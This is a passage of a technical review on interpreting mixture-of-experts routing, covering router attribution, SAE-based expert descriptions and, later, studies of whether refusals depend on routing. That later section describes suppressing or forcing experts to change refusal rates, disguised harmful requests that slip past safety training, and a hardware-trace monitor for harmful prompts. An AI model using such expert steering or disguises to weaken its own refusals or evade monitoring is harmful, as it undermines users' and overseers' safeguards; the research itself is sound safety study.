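| Feature | P | Q | R | Contribution to P's margin over Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Total | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | +0.8 |

P runs with a margin of 0.8. Removing feature A lowers the margin by 1.5, to −0.7, so P no longer runs. Removing feature C lowers it only to 0.7, so P still runs.

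The figure of −0.7 is slightly wrong, though, because feature A also lowered R's score, and removing it changes the runner-up. Without A, the scores for P, Q and R are 0.6, 1.3 and 1.6, so R runs instead of Q, and P's actual margin is −1.0. When a router picks one expert, a change of runner-up always makes the true margin lower than the formula predicts, so in a close case P could drop out even though its predicted margin is positive. When several experts run per token, the true margin can be higher or lower than predicted.

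Normalization is the other source of error. Before routing, the model divides the activation by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size. Removing a feature changes this divisor, which changes every other feature's contribution. Researchers usually hold the divisor fixed so that the contributions still add up to the margin. For a router without biases, this can't affect which experts are chosen, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. But many routers have biases, and DeepSeek-V3 adds its load-balancing bias after a sigmoid, so its selection margin isn't linear.

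Differentiating through the normalization gives different numbers. Doubling the whole activation doesn't change its normalized version, so for a router without biases these contributions must sum to zero rather than to the margin. Each one equals the fixed-divisor value minus the margin times the feature's share of the activation's squared length. If A, B and C have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, their contributions become +1.10, −1.04 and −0.06. Feature C now appears to oppose P, although the model hasn't changed, so an attribution is hard to interpret without knowing whether the divisor was held fixed.

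### From contributions to written descriptions

Lasy and colleagues use these contributions to describe in words when each expert runs. The October 2026 version of their paper covers four layers of OLMoE and five layers of GPT-OSS-20B. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features for the OLMoE layers and used existing public SAEs with 131,072 features for the GPT-OSS-20B layers.

They first checked whether SAE features predict routing by training a simple classifier for each expert on the features active at a token. At layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, these classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for a lookup table based on the current token and 0.59 for classifiers limited to the same number of individual neurons. At layer 4, a lookup table based on the current and previous tokens nearly matched the SAE classifiers, scoring 0.54 against 0.57. At layer 16, where the SAE left 19%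 of the variance unexplained, the neuron classifiers did better than the SAE classifiers, scoring 0.56 against 0.44.

The classifiers also needed many features. At layer 20, the F1 score rose from 0.28 with one active feature kept per token to 0.79 with all 128. An explanation that names a single cause for a routing decision will therefore usually leave out most of what determined it.

To choose the features for an expert's description, Lasy and colleagues compare a feature's average contribution on tokens where the expert runs with its average on tokens where it doesn't:

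$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}\big[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \text{ runs}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \text{ does not run}\big]$$

The plus sign means negative contributions count as zero. A feature that contributes 0.6 when the expert runs and 0.5 when it doesn't scores only 0.1, while one that contributes 0.3 and 0.05 scores 0.25 and ranks higher. In a comparison on GPT-OSS-20B, this method picked more predictive features than two simpler methods, one that ranked features by their raw strength and one that ranked them by how closely their directions matched the expert's router vector.

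Each feature goes to at most one expert, the one for which it scores highest, and each expert keeps its top 45 features. This makes the descriptions more distinct but also hides overlap. If a feature for weapons supported four experts, only one of the four descriptions could reflect it.

For each of the 45 features, the researchers collected passages where the feature was active, some in which the expert ran and others in which it did not. Comparing the two sets helps narrow the description. For example, a feature for opening brackets might lead to the expert only when the bracket follows a function name in code. Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote a single description from all the passages, merging features that showed the same pattern.

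The test was whether another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could predict routing from each expert's description. For each expert, it judged 100 new passages with some tokens highlighted. In 15 passages, the router had sent the highlighted tokens to the expert. In the other 85, the expert never ran and the highlights were random. GPT-5.6 Luna rated how well a highlighted token matched the description in its context on a scale from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a prediction that the expert ran.

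| Basis for the prediction | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from passages where the expert's output is largest (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description from passages with the highest routing scores | 0.42 | not reported |
| Description from SAE features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Always predicting that the expert ran would give an F1 score of 0.26, so all of these methods carry some information. For GPT-OSS-20B, the paper highlights an improvement of about 65% over the token list. The improvement over the best description written without SAE features is about 18%.

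A score of 0.49 still means many errors. On GPT-OSS-20B, about 47% of the positive predictions were correct, and the model found about 64% of the true cases. It identified roughly 10 of the 15 passages where the expert ran and wrongly flagged 11 others. The descriptions give a fair idea of an expert's typical inputs but can't reliably explain a single routing decision.

The new test is much harder than the earlier one, on which Herbst and colleagues' descriptions mostly scored above 0.8. Half the passages in the earlier test were positive, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67. On the new test, 19% of their method's descriptions for OLMoE were so narrow that they scored zero.

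Lasy and colleagues also had people repeat the model's task on 150 passages. Two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and people agreed with the model 86% of the time. These rates support using the model as a judge, but they don't make the descriptions more accurate.

The formula estimates what would happen if a feature were absent, but the paper reports no experiment that removes a feature and reruns the router. The paper also averages the contributions over many tokens and doesn't check them for individual decisions. The SAEs take their input from before the layer's attention step, but the router acts after it, so anything that attention brings in from other tokens at that layer has no feature of its own.

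### One domain per expert, or many unrelated features

A language model handles far more kinds of text than a layer has experts, so each expert must take on several. Lasy and colleagues contrast two accounts of how these kinds are grouped. Under domain specialization, an expert handles related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures. Under superposed specialization, it handles narrow features that are largely unrelated.

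They offer two reasons to expect the superposed kind. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, just as unrelated concepts can share neurons. Load balancing may also contribute, because if a training batch covers only a few subjects, spreading its tokens evenly over all the experts splits each subject among several of them. This second argument seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens should cover many subjects.

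To test the two accounts, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted each expert and grouped the features' written explanations by meaning, using about 50 clusters in all. A single coherent domain should put all 20 features in one cluster. Random assignment to 50 equal clusters would fill

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

of them on average. The actual averages were 11.3 clusters at layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE.

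These numbers rule out one narrow topic per expert, and they are closer to random assignment than to a single domain. They are weaker evidence against a broad domain such as medicine, which could fill several clusters, so predicting exactly one is too strict. However, 16.6 is the highest average that random assignment can produce with 50 clusters, and unequal clusters would lower it. Some of the apparent coherence may therefore come from unequal cluster sizes.

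The descriptions are more striking than the averages. One expert in GPT-OSS-20B activates on code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, words for bruises and other injuries, and electronic components such as diodes. Another activates on C preprocessor directives and on herbs and spices.

Early evidence suggests that the same mixing occurs inside experts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traced which neurons influenced the output on 23 short prompts in two mixture-of-experts models. Influence was spread unevenly across experts, and manual inspection suggested that single experts represent several features as combinations of a few neurons. The paper presents this as preliminary.

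If experts do mix many features, it may help to give each one its own dictionary of features. Bistras and Johnson (2026) tried this in *The Router Already Knows* at one layer of Google's Gemma 4, where the router's choice of experts also determined which dictionaries to use. The dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 48.1% for an equally large set indexed by the experts' rank in the routing scores. Part of the gain is expected mathematically, because each expert's output can vary in at most a quarter of the activation's dimensions. They haven't tested whether people can interpret the features.

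Superposed specialization is a reason to doubt labels such as "the safety expert". An average OLMoE expert processes 12.5% of all tokens. If one token in a thousand belongs to a dangerous request, and an average expert runs on every one of those tokens, 99.2% of the tokens it processes still come from other text. The fact that this expert ran would be weak evidence that a request was dangerous, and removing it could affect how the model handles the other text. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about an expert that often runs on Spanish. Its preference for Spanish is real, but Spanish is only a small part of what it processes.

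### How a router vector comes to respond to many things

The way routers learn helps explain this mixing. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, worked out the training updates. When the router sends a token with activation $x_t$ to expert $i$, the language-modeling loss changes the router vector $w_i$ by some multiple of $x_t$. Under plain gradient descent, the trained vector is therefore its starting value plus a weighted sum of the activations it was trained on, and the score of a new token is

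$$w_i \cdot x = w_i^{(0)}\cdot x + \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

The coefficient $a_t$ is positive if a higher score for the expert would have reduced the loss on that token. A high score thus means the new token resembles tokens the expert handled usefully in training. These tokens don't have to resemble one another. If some were about bruises and others about diodes, the vector can point partly toward both.

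The expert's input weights receive updates along the same directions, so the router and the expert should come to respond to the same things. Ahrac and colleagues found that higher router scores went with stronger responses inside the selected expert in OLMoE, a DeepSeek-V4 model and Qwen3-30B-A3B. To test this causally in OLMoE, they held the choice of experts and their weights fixed and removed the part of the experts' input that lies along the router vector, one layer at a time. In 15 of the 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing one of 32 control directions. The expert therefore also uses the information that decides the routing.

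The older kind of load balancing disturbs this pattern. Its penalty updates every router vector on every token, including the vectors of experts that did not run, so all the vectors pick up a common component. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with about a billion parameters that differed only in the balancing method. The average cosine similarity between router vectors ranged across layers from 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and from 0.13 to 0.32 with adjustable biases.

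This is a good reason to attribute the margin instead of the raw score. If all the router vectors share a large component, a feature aligned with that component will seem to support every expert strongly. The shared component cancels in the difference $w_i - w_j$. Such a component may also explain why matching features directly to an expert's router vector worked less well in *RouterInterp*.

To test how much of the routing this account explains, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with running averages of the activations each expert had received, and sent each token to the experts with the most similar averages. Perplexity was only 2.6% higher than with the learned router with adjustable biases (15.40 versus 15.01). The extra loss was 2.7 times as large on tokens with the narrowest routing margins as on those with the widest. The averages seem to capture typical cases but not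 borderline ones, where a small change to the input can switch experts.

### Which earlier layers set the score

SAE features describe what is in the activation when the router acts, but not how it got there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, divide the router's input by origin instead. The activation at layer $L$ is the token's embedding $x_0$ (its initial vector) plus the outputs $a_c$ of the attention layers and $m_c$ of the expert layers so far. An expert's score splits in the same way:

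$$\ell_i = w_i\cdot N(x_0) + \sum_{c \le L} w_i\cdot N(a_c) + \sum_{c < L} w_i\cdot N(m_c)$$

$N$ is the normalization with its divisor held fixed, so the parts add up exactly. A positive part promotes the expert and a negative part inhibits it.

They measured a component's influence on a layer's routing by the variance, across experts, of the amount it adds to their scores. A component that adds 2 to every score has zero variance and no influence, because the ranking stays the same. They applied this measure to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using short excerpts of web text.

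In OLMoE, the token itself directly influences routing mostly in the first two layers, and its influence falls quickly after that. From about the fifth layer on, earlier expert layers usually influence routing more than attention layers do, so a router's choice depends heavily on which experts ran before it. Among OLMoE's attention layers, mostly the first two promote experts, while many layers inhibit them, most strongly late in the model.

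A few experts have an outsized and lasting effect on later routing. In OLMoE (numbering layers and experts from zero), the influence of expert 9 in layer 1 peaks around layer 6, while the influence of expert 30 in layer 2 keeps growing until the last layer. When Li, Zhang and colleagues zeroed each layer-1 expert's contributions in turn, expert 9 changed the ranking of the selected experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 far more than any other. This test drops one term from a sum, so it mainly confirms that high variance translates into changed rankings. A separate, more informative ablation showed that expert 9 controls whether expert 14 in layer 4 becomes active, and that the two strongly affect later routing only when both are present.

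However, a component with high variance doesn't necessarily help explain why two tokens went to different experts. A component that added 3 to one expert's score and subtracted 3 from another's on every token would have high variance, but it would act like a fixed bias. The variance also counts changes to the scores of experts that had no chance of running. Applying the same decomposition to the margin, by replacing $w_i$ with $w_i - w_j$, and comparing the results across tokens reduces both problems.

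The decomposition can also trace an expert's score back to positions in the text. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its contribution to the score splits into one piece per token. On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads that help the model find the right name tended to influence routing more than heads with no clear role in the task. But beyond the first layer, the vector at the position of "Mary" also contains information from the words before it, so the piece assigned to that position doesn't reflect that word alone. The contributions of earlier experts are even harder to trace, because each expert is a nonlinear function of its input and a router had to select it first.

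### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are two general attribution methods for nonlinear functions. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input and adds up the slopes along the way. For a smooth function, the attributions sum to the total change in the output. A Shapley value is a feature's effect averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added.

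Very little published work applies either method to a gate's own decision. There is little need to for the last step, because the margin is linear in the features when the runner-up and the divisor are fixed. With a baseline of zero, both methods then return exactly the contributions $c_f$. They would add information only about the path from the input words through the earlier layers.

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracing a routing decision back to features of the input. It reports that integrated gradients traced 28% of the attribution for expert activations in Qwen1.5-MoE to specific attention heads. However, the paper gives almost no detail about the calculation, and its example is a path from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21. That path is impossible because the model runs layer 21 before layer 22 when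 it processes a token.

The interventions are somewhat more convincing. Suppressing one head in layer 19 lowered the average routing probability of the top four experts by 54% and a measure of factual recall by 29%. Forcing one expert in layer 20 to run brought recall back to 85% of its original level. But without the same test on other heads, it isn't clear that this head is special.

Other work uses Shapley values in gated models for different purposes. *FEAMOE* (2022) calculates them for a mixture's prediction by adding up the experts' own Shapley values, weighted by the gate. This leaves out any effect a feature has on the prediction by changing the gate's weights. Suppose one expert always outputs 1, another always outputs 0, and a feature raises the first expert's weight from 0.2 to 0.9. The feature raises the prediction by 0.7, but its Shapley value for each expert is zero, so the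 weighted sum is also zero.

*SHAPE* (2026) assigns Shapley-style values to experts, based on which ones run together, and uses those values to decide which experts to delete. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026) uses attributions to set the gate's weights and finds that they aren't automatically reliable for this purpose. None of the three explains why a gate chose as it did.

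The jumps in a router's behavior are a serious obstacle to extending these methods. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used integrated gradients to attribute OLMoE's output to the words in its input. When the routers could choose new experts along the path, the total of the attributions missed the actual change in output by a median of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the experts frozen to the original choice, the gap fell steadily, from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. But freezing the experts doesn't help explain the routing, because it removes the routing decision.

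A ranking of the influential words can still be informative when the attribution amounts don't add up. For 91% of the targets, deleting the words that Nguyen's method ranked highest changed the output more than deleting words in random order.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured the same obstacle working forward, from the experts to the model's answer. They replaced active experts in two recent models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, and used gradients to predict how far this would shift the model's preference between two answers. When they held the later layers' choice of experts fixed, the average prediction error fell by a factor of more than 200 in Qwen and almost 90 in Gemma, although the shifts stayed over 90% as large. Nearly all of the error therefore came from later routers switching experts. Using 20 gradient samples instead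 of five made almost no difference.

Xu and colleagues added an estimate of these switches to the gradient method, which lowered the error on one set of exam questions by 60% in Qwen and 47% in Gemma. But their current implementation takes more compute than making the change and running the model. For a single routing decision, an auditor with the model's files may do better to use the margin formula only to shortlist features, then remove each one and rerun the router. With the SAEs for GPT-OSS-20B, testing every active feature at a token would take about 64 or 128 runs, depending on the version.

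## Whether refusal and other safety behavior depend on routing

There are two main accounts of how a mixture-of-experts model refuses a harmful request. In the first, routers send harmful requests to distinct experts, which produce the refusal. In the second, routers respond to the request's subject and wording, as they do with any text, and the refusal arises inside whichever experts run.

If the first account is right, a routing log could show whether a model's safety mechanism operated on a given request. If the second is right, the log would look much the same whether the model refused or complied. Neither account fits the evidence perfectly, and which one fits better seems to depend partly on how the developer trained the model.

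### Experts that run more often during refusals

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, argue for the first account. Their method, SteerMoE, looks for experts that run at different rates in two contrasting sets of text. If set 1 has $N^{(1)}$ tokens and the router selects expert $i$ for $A_i^{(1)}$ of them, and likewise for set 2, the expert's score is the risk difference:

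$$\Delta_i = \frac{A_i^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A_i^{(2)}}{N^{(2)}}$$

An expert that runs on 300 of 1,000 tokens in the first set and 450 of 3,000 in the second scores 0.30 − 0.15, or 0.15.

For safety, both sets use the same harmful questions from BeaverTails, each followed by a stock refusal in one set and an unsafe answer in the other. Fayyaz and colleagues count only the tokens in the reply. They also study faithfulness, which means basing an answer on a supplied document. For that, they use the same questions with the document in one set and without it in the other, and count only the tokens in the question.

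They then raised the router scores of the experts most associated with the wanted behavior and lowered those of the experts most associated with its opposite, without retraining. Across six models, this improved safety by up to 20 percentage points and faithfulness by up to 27. The 20-point gain came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose share of safe responses to a set of disguised harmful requests rose from 7% to 27%. On undisguised requests, Qwen3 already responded safely at least 98% of the time. Mixtral had more room to improve, and its share of safe responses rose from 66% to 80% on one test set and by 3 to 5 points on three others. All the models still answered all 100 harmless requests that contained misleading verbs, such as "capture", so the gains didn't come from refusing indiscriminately.

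Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that the router in effect handles safety as a separate task with its own small group of experts. Their results show that some experts can shift how often a model refuses. They are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on those experts to decide whether to refuse, because refusals have a narrow vocabulary. Suppose a refusal has 12 tokens, three of which go to an expert that handles apologies, while an unsafe answer has 200 tokens, ten of which go to the same expert. The expert's risk difference of 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 would make it look like a safety expert. Forcing it to run would make apologetic words more likely, and a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Similarly, when researchers forced Qwen3's clock-time experts to run for just four tokens, the model kept writing digits.

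The main results compare the steered models with unmodified ones, so they don't show how much steering other experts in the same way would have changed.

### The same request, refused or answered

The case for the second account rests on a very similar comparison. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) put each harmful request into the input of three models twice, once followed by a refusal and once by a compliant answer, and recorded the routing on the reply's tokens. As a control, they compared refusals of *different* requests. If refusals had their own experts, these refusals should have similar routing whatever the requests were about. If routing follows the request, it should be more similar between a refusal and an answer to the same request than between refusals of different ones.

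They used two measures of similarity. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two sets of routing weights, $p$ and $q$, with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

In this form it is 0 when the weights are identical and 1 when the two inputs share no experts. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two experts diverge from weights of 0.4 and 0.6 by only 0.03. Zhang and colleagues average the divergence over tokens and layers. (Their highest value, 0.7072, would be impossible with natural logarithms, which give a maximum of 0.693.)

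The second measure is top-8 overlap. For each input and layer, they add up every expert's routing weight over the input's tokens and list the eight experts with the largest totals. The overlap is the number of experts on both inputs' lists, averaged over layers. On average, two random lists would share two experts in GPT-OSS-20B, one in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Model | Overlap, refusal and answer to one request | Overlap, refusals of different requests | Divergence, refusal and answer to one request | Divergence, refusals of different requests |
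|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

In all three models, refusing and answering the same request produced more similar routing than refusing two different requests. This contradicts SteerMoE less than it seems to, because SteerMoE picks out the few experts with the largest differences, whereas these figures average over all of them. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers with eight listed experts each, so an overlap of 7.92 means that about two of the 192 experts changed between refusal and compliance. In Qwen3, about 39 of 384 changed. Zhang and colleagues accept that some experts may be linked to particular behaviors, and claim only that behavior can change while most of the routing stays the same.

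It is hard to explain why routing in Qwen3 diverged 26 times as much between refusals of different requests as between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request. Refusals use much the same words, and routing depends strongly on words, so two refusals should have fairly similar routing. A refusal and a compliant answer have few words in common. The gap is much smaller in the overlap figures for Qwen3. One possible explanation is that the measurement included some of the request's tokens. This would make same-request pairs look alike, because a model processes text from left to right and routes those tokens identically whatever reply follows. But the paper's stated method counts only the reply.

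In a second comparison, Zhang and colleagues put the same refusal-inducing sentence before ordinary coding and translation requests and measured the routing on the words of the original request. The sentence changed the routing very little, producing a divergence of 0.010 for coding and 0.035 for translation. Coding and translation diverged from each other by 0.41, or by 0.34 when both had the added sentence. A large gap between the two tasks was likely anyway, because one set was Python functions and the other was Cherokee–English translation. The comparison measures routing while the model reads the request, not while it writes the refusal.

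### Separating harmful intent from topic

In the same data, harmful requests diverged from coding requests by 0.52 and from translation requests by 0.71, more than coding and translation requests diverged from each other. The harmful requests were English sentences about subjects such as identity theft and hacking, so topic, language and format differed along with intent. The divergence alone therefore doesn't show that the router recognizes harm.

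Most comparisons of harmful and harmless prompts have this problem. Suppose an expert runs on 40% of tokens in texts about chemistry and 10% of tokens in other texts, whatever the writer's purpose. If half of the harmful prompts concern chemistry, but only 5% of the harmless ones do, the expert will run on 25% of the harmful tokens and 11.5% of the harmless ones. It would look like a harm detector even though it responds only to chemistry. The difference would disappear if each harmful prompt were paired with a harmless one on the same topic, so only matched pairs can show whether an expert responds to harm or to topic.

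Zhang and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless rewrites that had a similar structure. For example, they rewrote a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity as a request for instructions on getting a legal identity. Routing diverged by 0.101 between the requests in these pairs, compared with 0.236 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.228 for random pairs of harmless ones. Changing the subject therefore affected routing more than twice as much as changing the intent.

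The divergence between matched pairs was still over 40% of the divergence between random ones, and its cause is unclear. Some rewrites also changed the topic, such as when a request about deceiving one's boss became one about getting a good job. Even the closest pairs differ in the words that express the intent, and the router may be responding only to those words. A further control would change the same number of words but leave the intent harmful, for instance by replacing "identity" with "bicycle" in the request about stealing. If those pairs also diverged by about 0.1, there would be no evidence that the router responds to intent.

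Other work also gives reasons to doubt that a few experts specialize in safety. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that, in two of three models, experts labeled as safety experts from routing statistics were a poor guide to where refusal could be changed. *RouterInterp* provides evidence that single experts respond to many unrelated features.

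In a small course project, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) compared Mixtral's routing on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Mixtral has 32 layers of eight experts, or 256 layer-expert pairs. Siddiky ranked these pairs by how often the router selected them and counted how many it took to cover 80% of the routing. The average was 151.1 for harmless prompts and 154.3 for harmful ones, compared with 205 if the router used every expert equally. Routing was therefore spread widely in both cases, with no sign that harmful prompts went to a small group of experts.

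Those counts measure how concentrated the routing is, but not whether the two groups of prompts use the same experts. Siddiky also compared the groups pair by pair and classed 216 of the 256 pairs as shared, 22 as favoring harmless prompts and 18 as favoring harmful ones. Some of those 40 differences could easily be due to chance or topic, since each group had ten prompts and the thresholds were chosen after looking at the data. Splitting the harmless prompts into two groups and repeating the comparison would show how many differences to expect when intent is the same.

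Siddiky also ran two small tests in which suppressing five experts reduced refusals among 100 harmful prompts, by 10 in the first test and 12 in the second. But the unmodified model's refusals varied by about as much between the tests, from 24 in the first to 34 in the second. In the first test, 18 responses changed from refusal to compliance and eight changed the other way. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The second test had a clearer split of 15 to three. Neither test compared these results with the effect of suppressing five randomly chosen experts.

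### How safety training can come to depend on routing

A more direct test is to change a model's routing and see whether it still refuses. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, using models that had gone through extra safety training. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, can reduce harmful answers by routing harmful requests away from the experts that tend to produce them, while leaving those experts unchanged.

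The researchers tested OLMoE on three sets of disguised harmful requests that the original model often answered. They recorded the original model's routing as it read each request, then made the safety-trained model use that routing while reading the same request and let it write its reply normally. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, RASA. The table shows the percentage of responses that another language model judged harmless.

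| Requests | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Second set | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Third set | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Restoring the old routing removed 51% to 73% of the safety gain from ordinary fine-tuning, but only 4% to 11% of the gain from RASA. Both accounts of refusal can therefore be partly true of the same model. After ordinary fine-tuning, much of OLMoE's safety gain depended on the new routing, but the rest survived without it and so must have come from changes elsewhere in the model.

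The exact split is less certain because ordinary fine-tuning had changed the routing five to nine times as much as RASA had, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Restoring the old routing therefore disturbed the ordinarily fine-tuned model more, and a large disturbance might weaken any newly trained behavior. Testing routing changes of the same size in other directions would show how much of the drop was specific to the old routing.

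RASA is meant to prevent the shortcut by training the experts and the router separately. It repeats four steps:

1. Pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a disguised version that it answers, discarding any pair that doesn't meet both conditions.
2. Subtract each expert's activation rate on the plain versions from its rate on the disguised ones, much as in SteerMoE, and select the experts with the largest differences.
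3. Freeze the router and train only the selected experts to refuse the disguised requests.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat the disguised requests like the plain ones.

The last step minimizes the KL divergence between the router's average weights on the plain requests, $\bar{p}$, and on the disguised ones, $\bar{q}$, over the model's $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_e \bar{p}_{l,e}\,\log\frac{\bar{p}_{l,e}}{\bar{q}_{l,e}}$$

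Liang and colleagues call the selected experts safety-critical and offer two tests as causal evidence. Restoring those experts' original parameters lowered the harmless rate from 100% to 31%, while restoring an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying the trained experts into the original model raised its harmless rate from 10% to 74%. The results show that RASA stored most of the new refusal behavior in the experts it trained. This finding was close to guaranteed, since most of the randomly chosen experts had never changed. The tests don't show that the same experts controlled refusal before the training.

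The location of the experts is another reason for doubt. RASA selected 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, all in the first six layers, which have only 384 experts. SteerMoE's safety experts were mostly in the middle layers. The results probably differ because the methods compare different things. RASA compares a plain request with a disguised one, and the disguise changes the surface of the text, to which early layers are especially sensitive. Liang and colleagues also found that the average differences were about as large in later layers. The early layers dominated the selection because their routing varied more from one training batch to the next. Training these experts may be a good way to teach refusal even if the model normally recognizes harm elsewhere.

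As a defense, RASA worked well on single requests. When training combined all three kinds of disguise, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless responses at least 98% of the time. Both models also wrongly refused more harmless requests that sounded sensitive, with the rate rising from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these rates to between 50% and 97%. But about half of long conversations that adapted to the model's replies still ended in a harmful response, even after training on an extended version of RASA.

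An auditor who has both the original and the safety-trained model could use the same restoration test to measure how much of the added safety depends on routing. A routing log from the trained model alone wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't record what the experts the router avoided would have done.

### Flagging harmful requests from hardware traces

Routing could help detect harmful requests even if refusals don't depend on it. In *ROUTESCAN*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a system for a regulator to monitor a model's use without reading users' prompts. A graphics processor (GPU) starts more threads, or parallel units of work, when an expert has more tokens to process. The number of threads therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the router sent to each expert. In a check on OLMoE, the number of threads rose linearly with the number of tokens.

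RouteScan records the thread counts while the model reads the prompt, before it writes anything. If $n_{l,e}$ is the count for expert $e$ in layer $l$, the expert's share of the layer's work is

$$p_{l,e} = \frac{n_{l,e}}{\sum_{e'} n_{l,e'}}$$

Dividing by the total keeps prompts from standing out just because they are long. RouteScan adds four numbers per layer that describe how widely the work is spread across experts, such as the fraction of experts that ran at all. For OLMoE, this makes 1,088 numbers per request. RouteScan keeps those that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts consistently across several datasets, and a logistic regression combines them into a risk score.

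As controls, Lv and colleagues made a harmless version of each harmful prompt by replacing the malicious words and keeping the phrasing, and they kept all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. They also tested on four datasets not used in training. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It ranged from 0.919 to 0.999 across four models, two types of GPU and the four held-out datasets. With a fixed cutoff, RouteScan classified between 85% and 98% of prompts correctly.

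This is compatible with the finding that matched harmful and harmless requests have fairly similar routing, because many small differences can add up to a reliable signal. If each of 100 independent measurements differs between the two groups by only 0.2 standard deviations, combining them gives an AUROC of 0.92. Similarly, in Lv and colleagues' data, harmful prompts and their harmless partners overlapped heavily on a map made without using the labels, but a method that searched for a separating direction found one that classified them with an F1 score of 0.89.

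The controls rule out sentence structure as the explanation, and the held-out datasets make it unlikely that RouteScan learned features specific to one dataset. Vocabulary could still explain the results, because the malicious words are what differs within each pair. A router that sends words about weapons or fraud to particular experts would produce the same results without representing harm. Testing on new datasets doesn't solve this, since collections of harmful prompts tend to cover similar subjects. A stricter control would include harmless requests that contain the alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and harmful requests that avoid them.

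RouteScan also detected harmful requests in disguises that were absent from its training data, with an AUROC of at least 0.954. The harmless prompts in that test weren't disguised, so the detector could have succeeded partly by detecting the disguise. Giving the harmless prompts the same disguises would remove that possibility.

A detector that is highly accurate on balanced test data would still raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 90% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A regulator could use such scores to compare models or time periods, or to choose requests for closer review, but shouldn't treat one alarm as proof of misuse.

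RouteScan can't show whether a model's safety behavior worked, either. It takes its measurements before the reply begins, so a harmful request gets the same score whether the model then refuses or complies.

### What routing records can reveal about users and training data

RouteScan is appealing because the regulator never sees the prompts, so Lv and colleagues tested how much private information the thread counts contain. They trained a model to reconstruct made-up medical prompts from the counts. The reconstructions shared few words with the originals and never recovered an exact name, date, identifier or clinical value. But the counts did contain some information about whether a prompt concerned cancer. Predictions based on them had an AUROC of 0.746 on types of scenario that were absent from training.

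These results apply to totals for a whole prompt. According to *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a log that lists the experts for each token contains much more detail, and earlier work by Nuriyev and Kulp showed that such a log can reveal much of the text.

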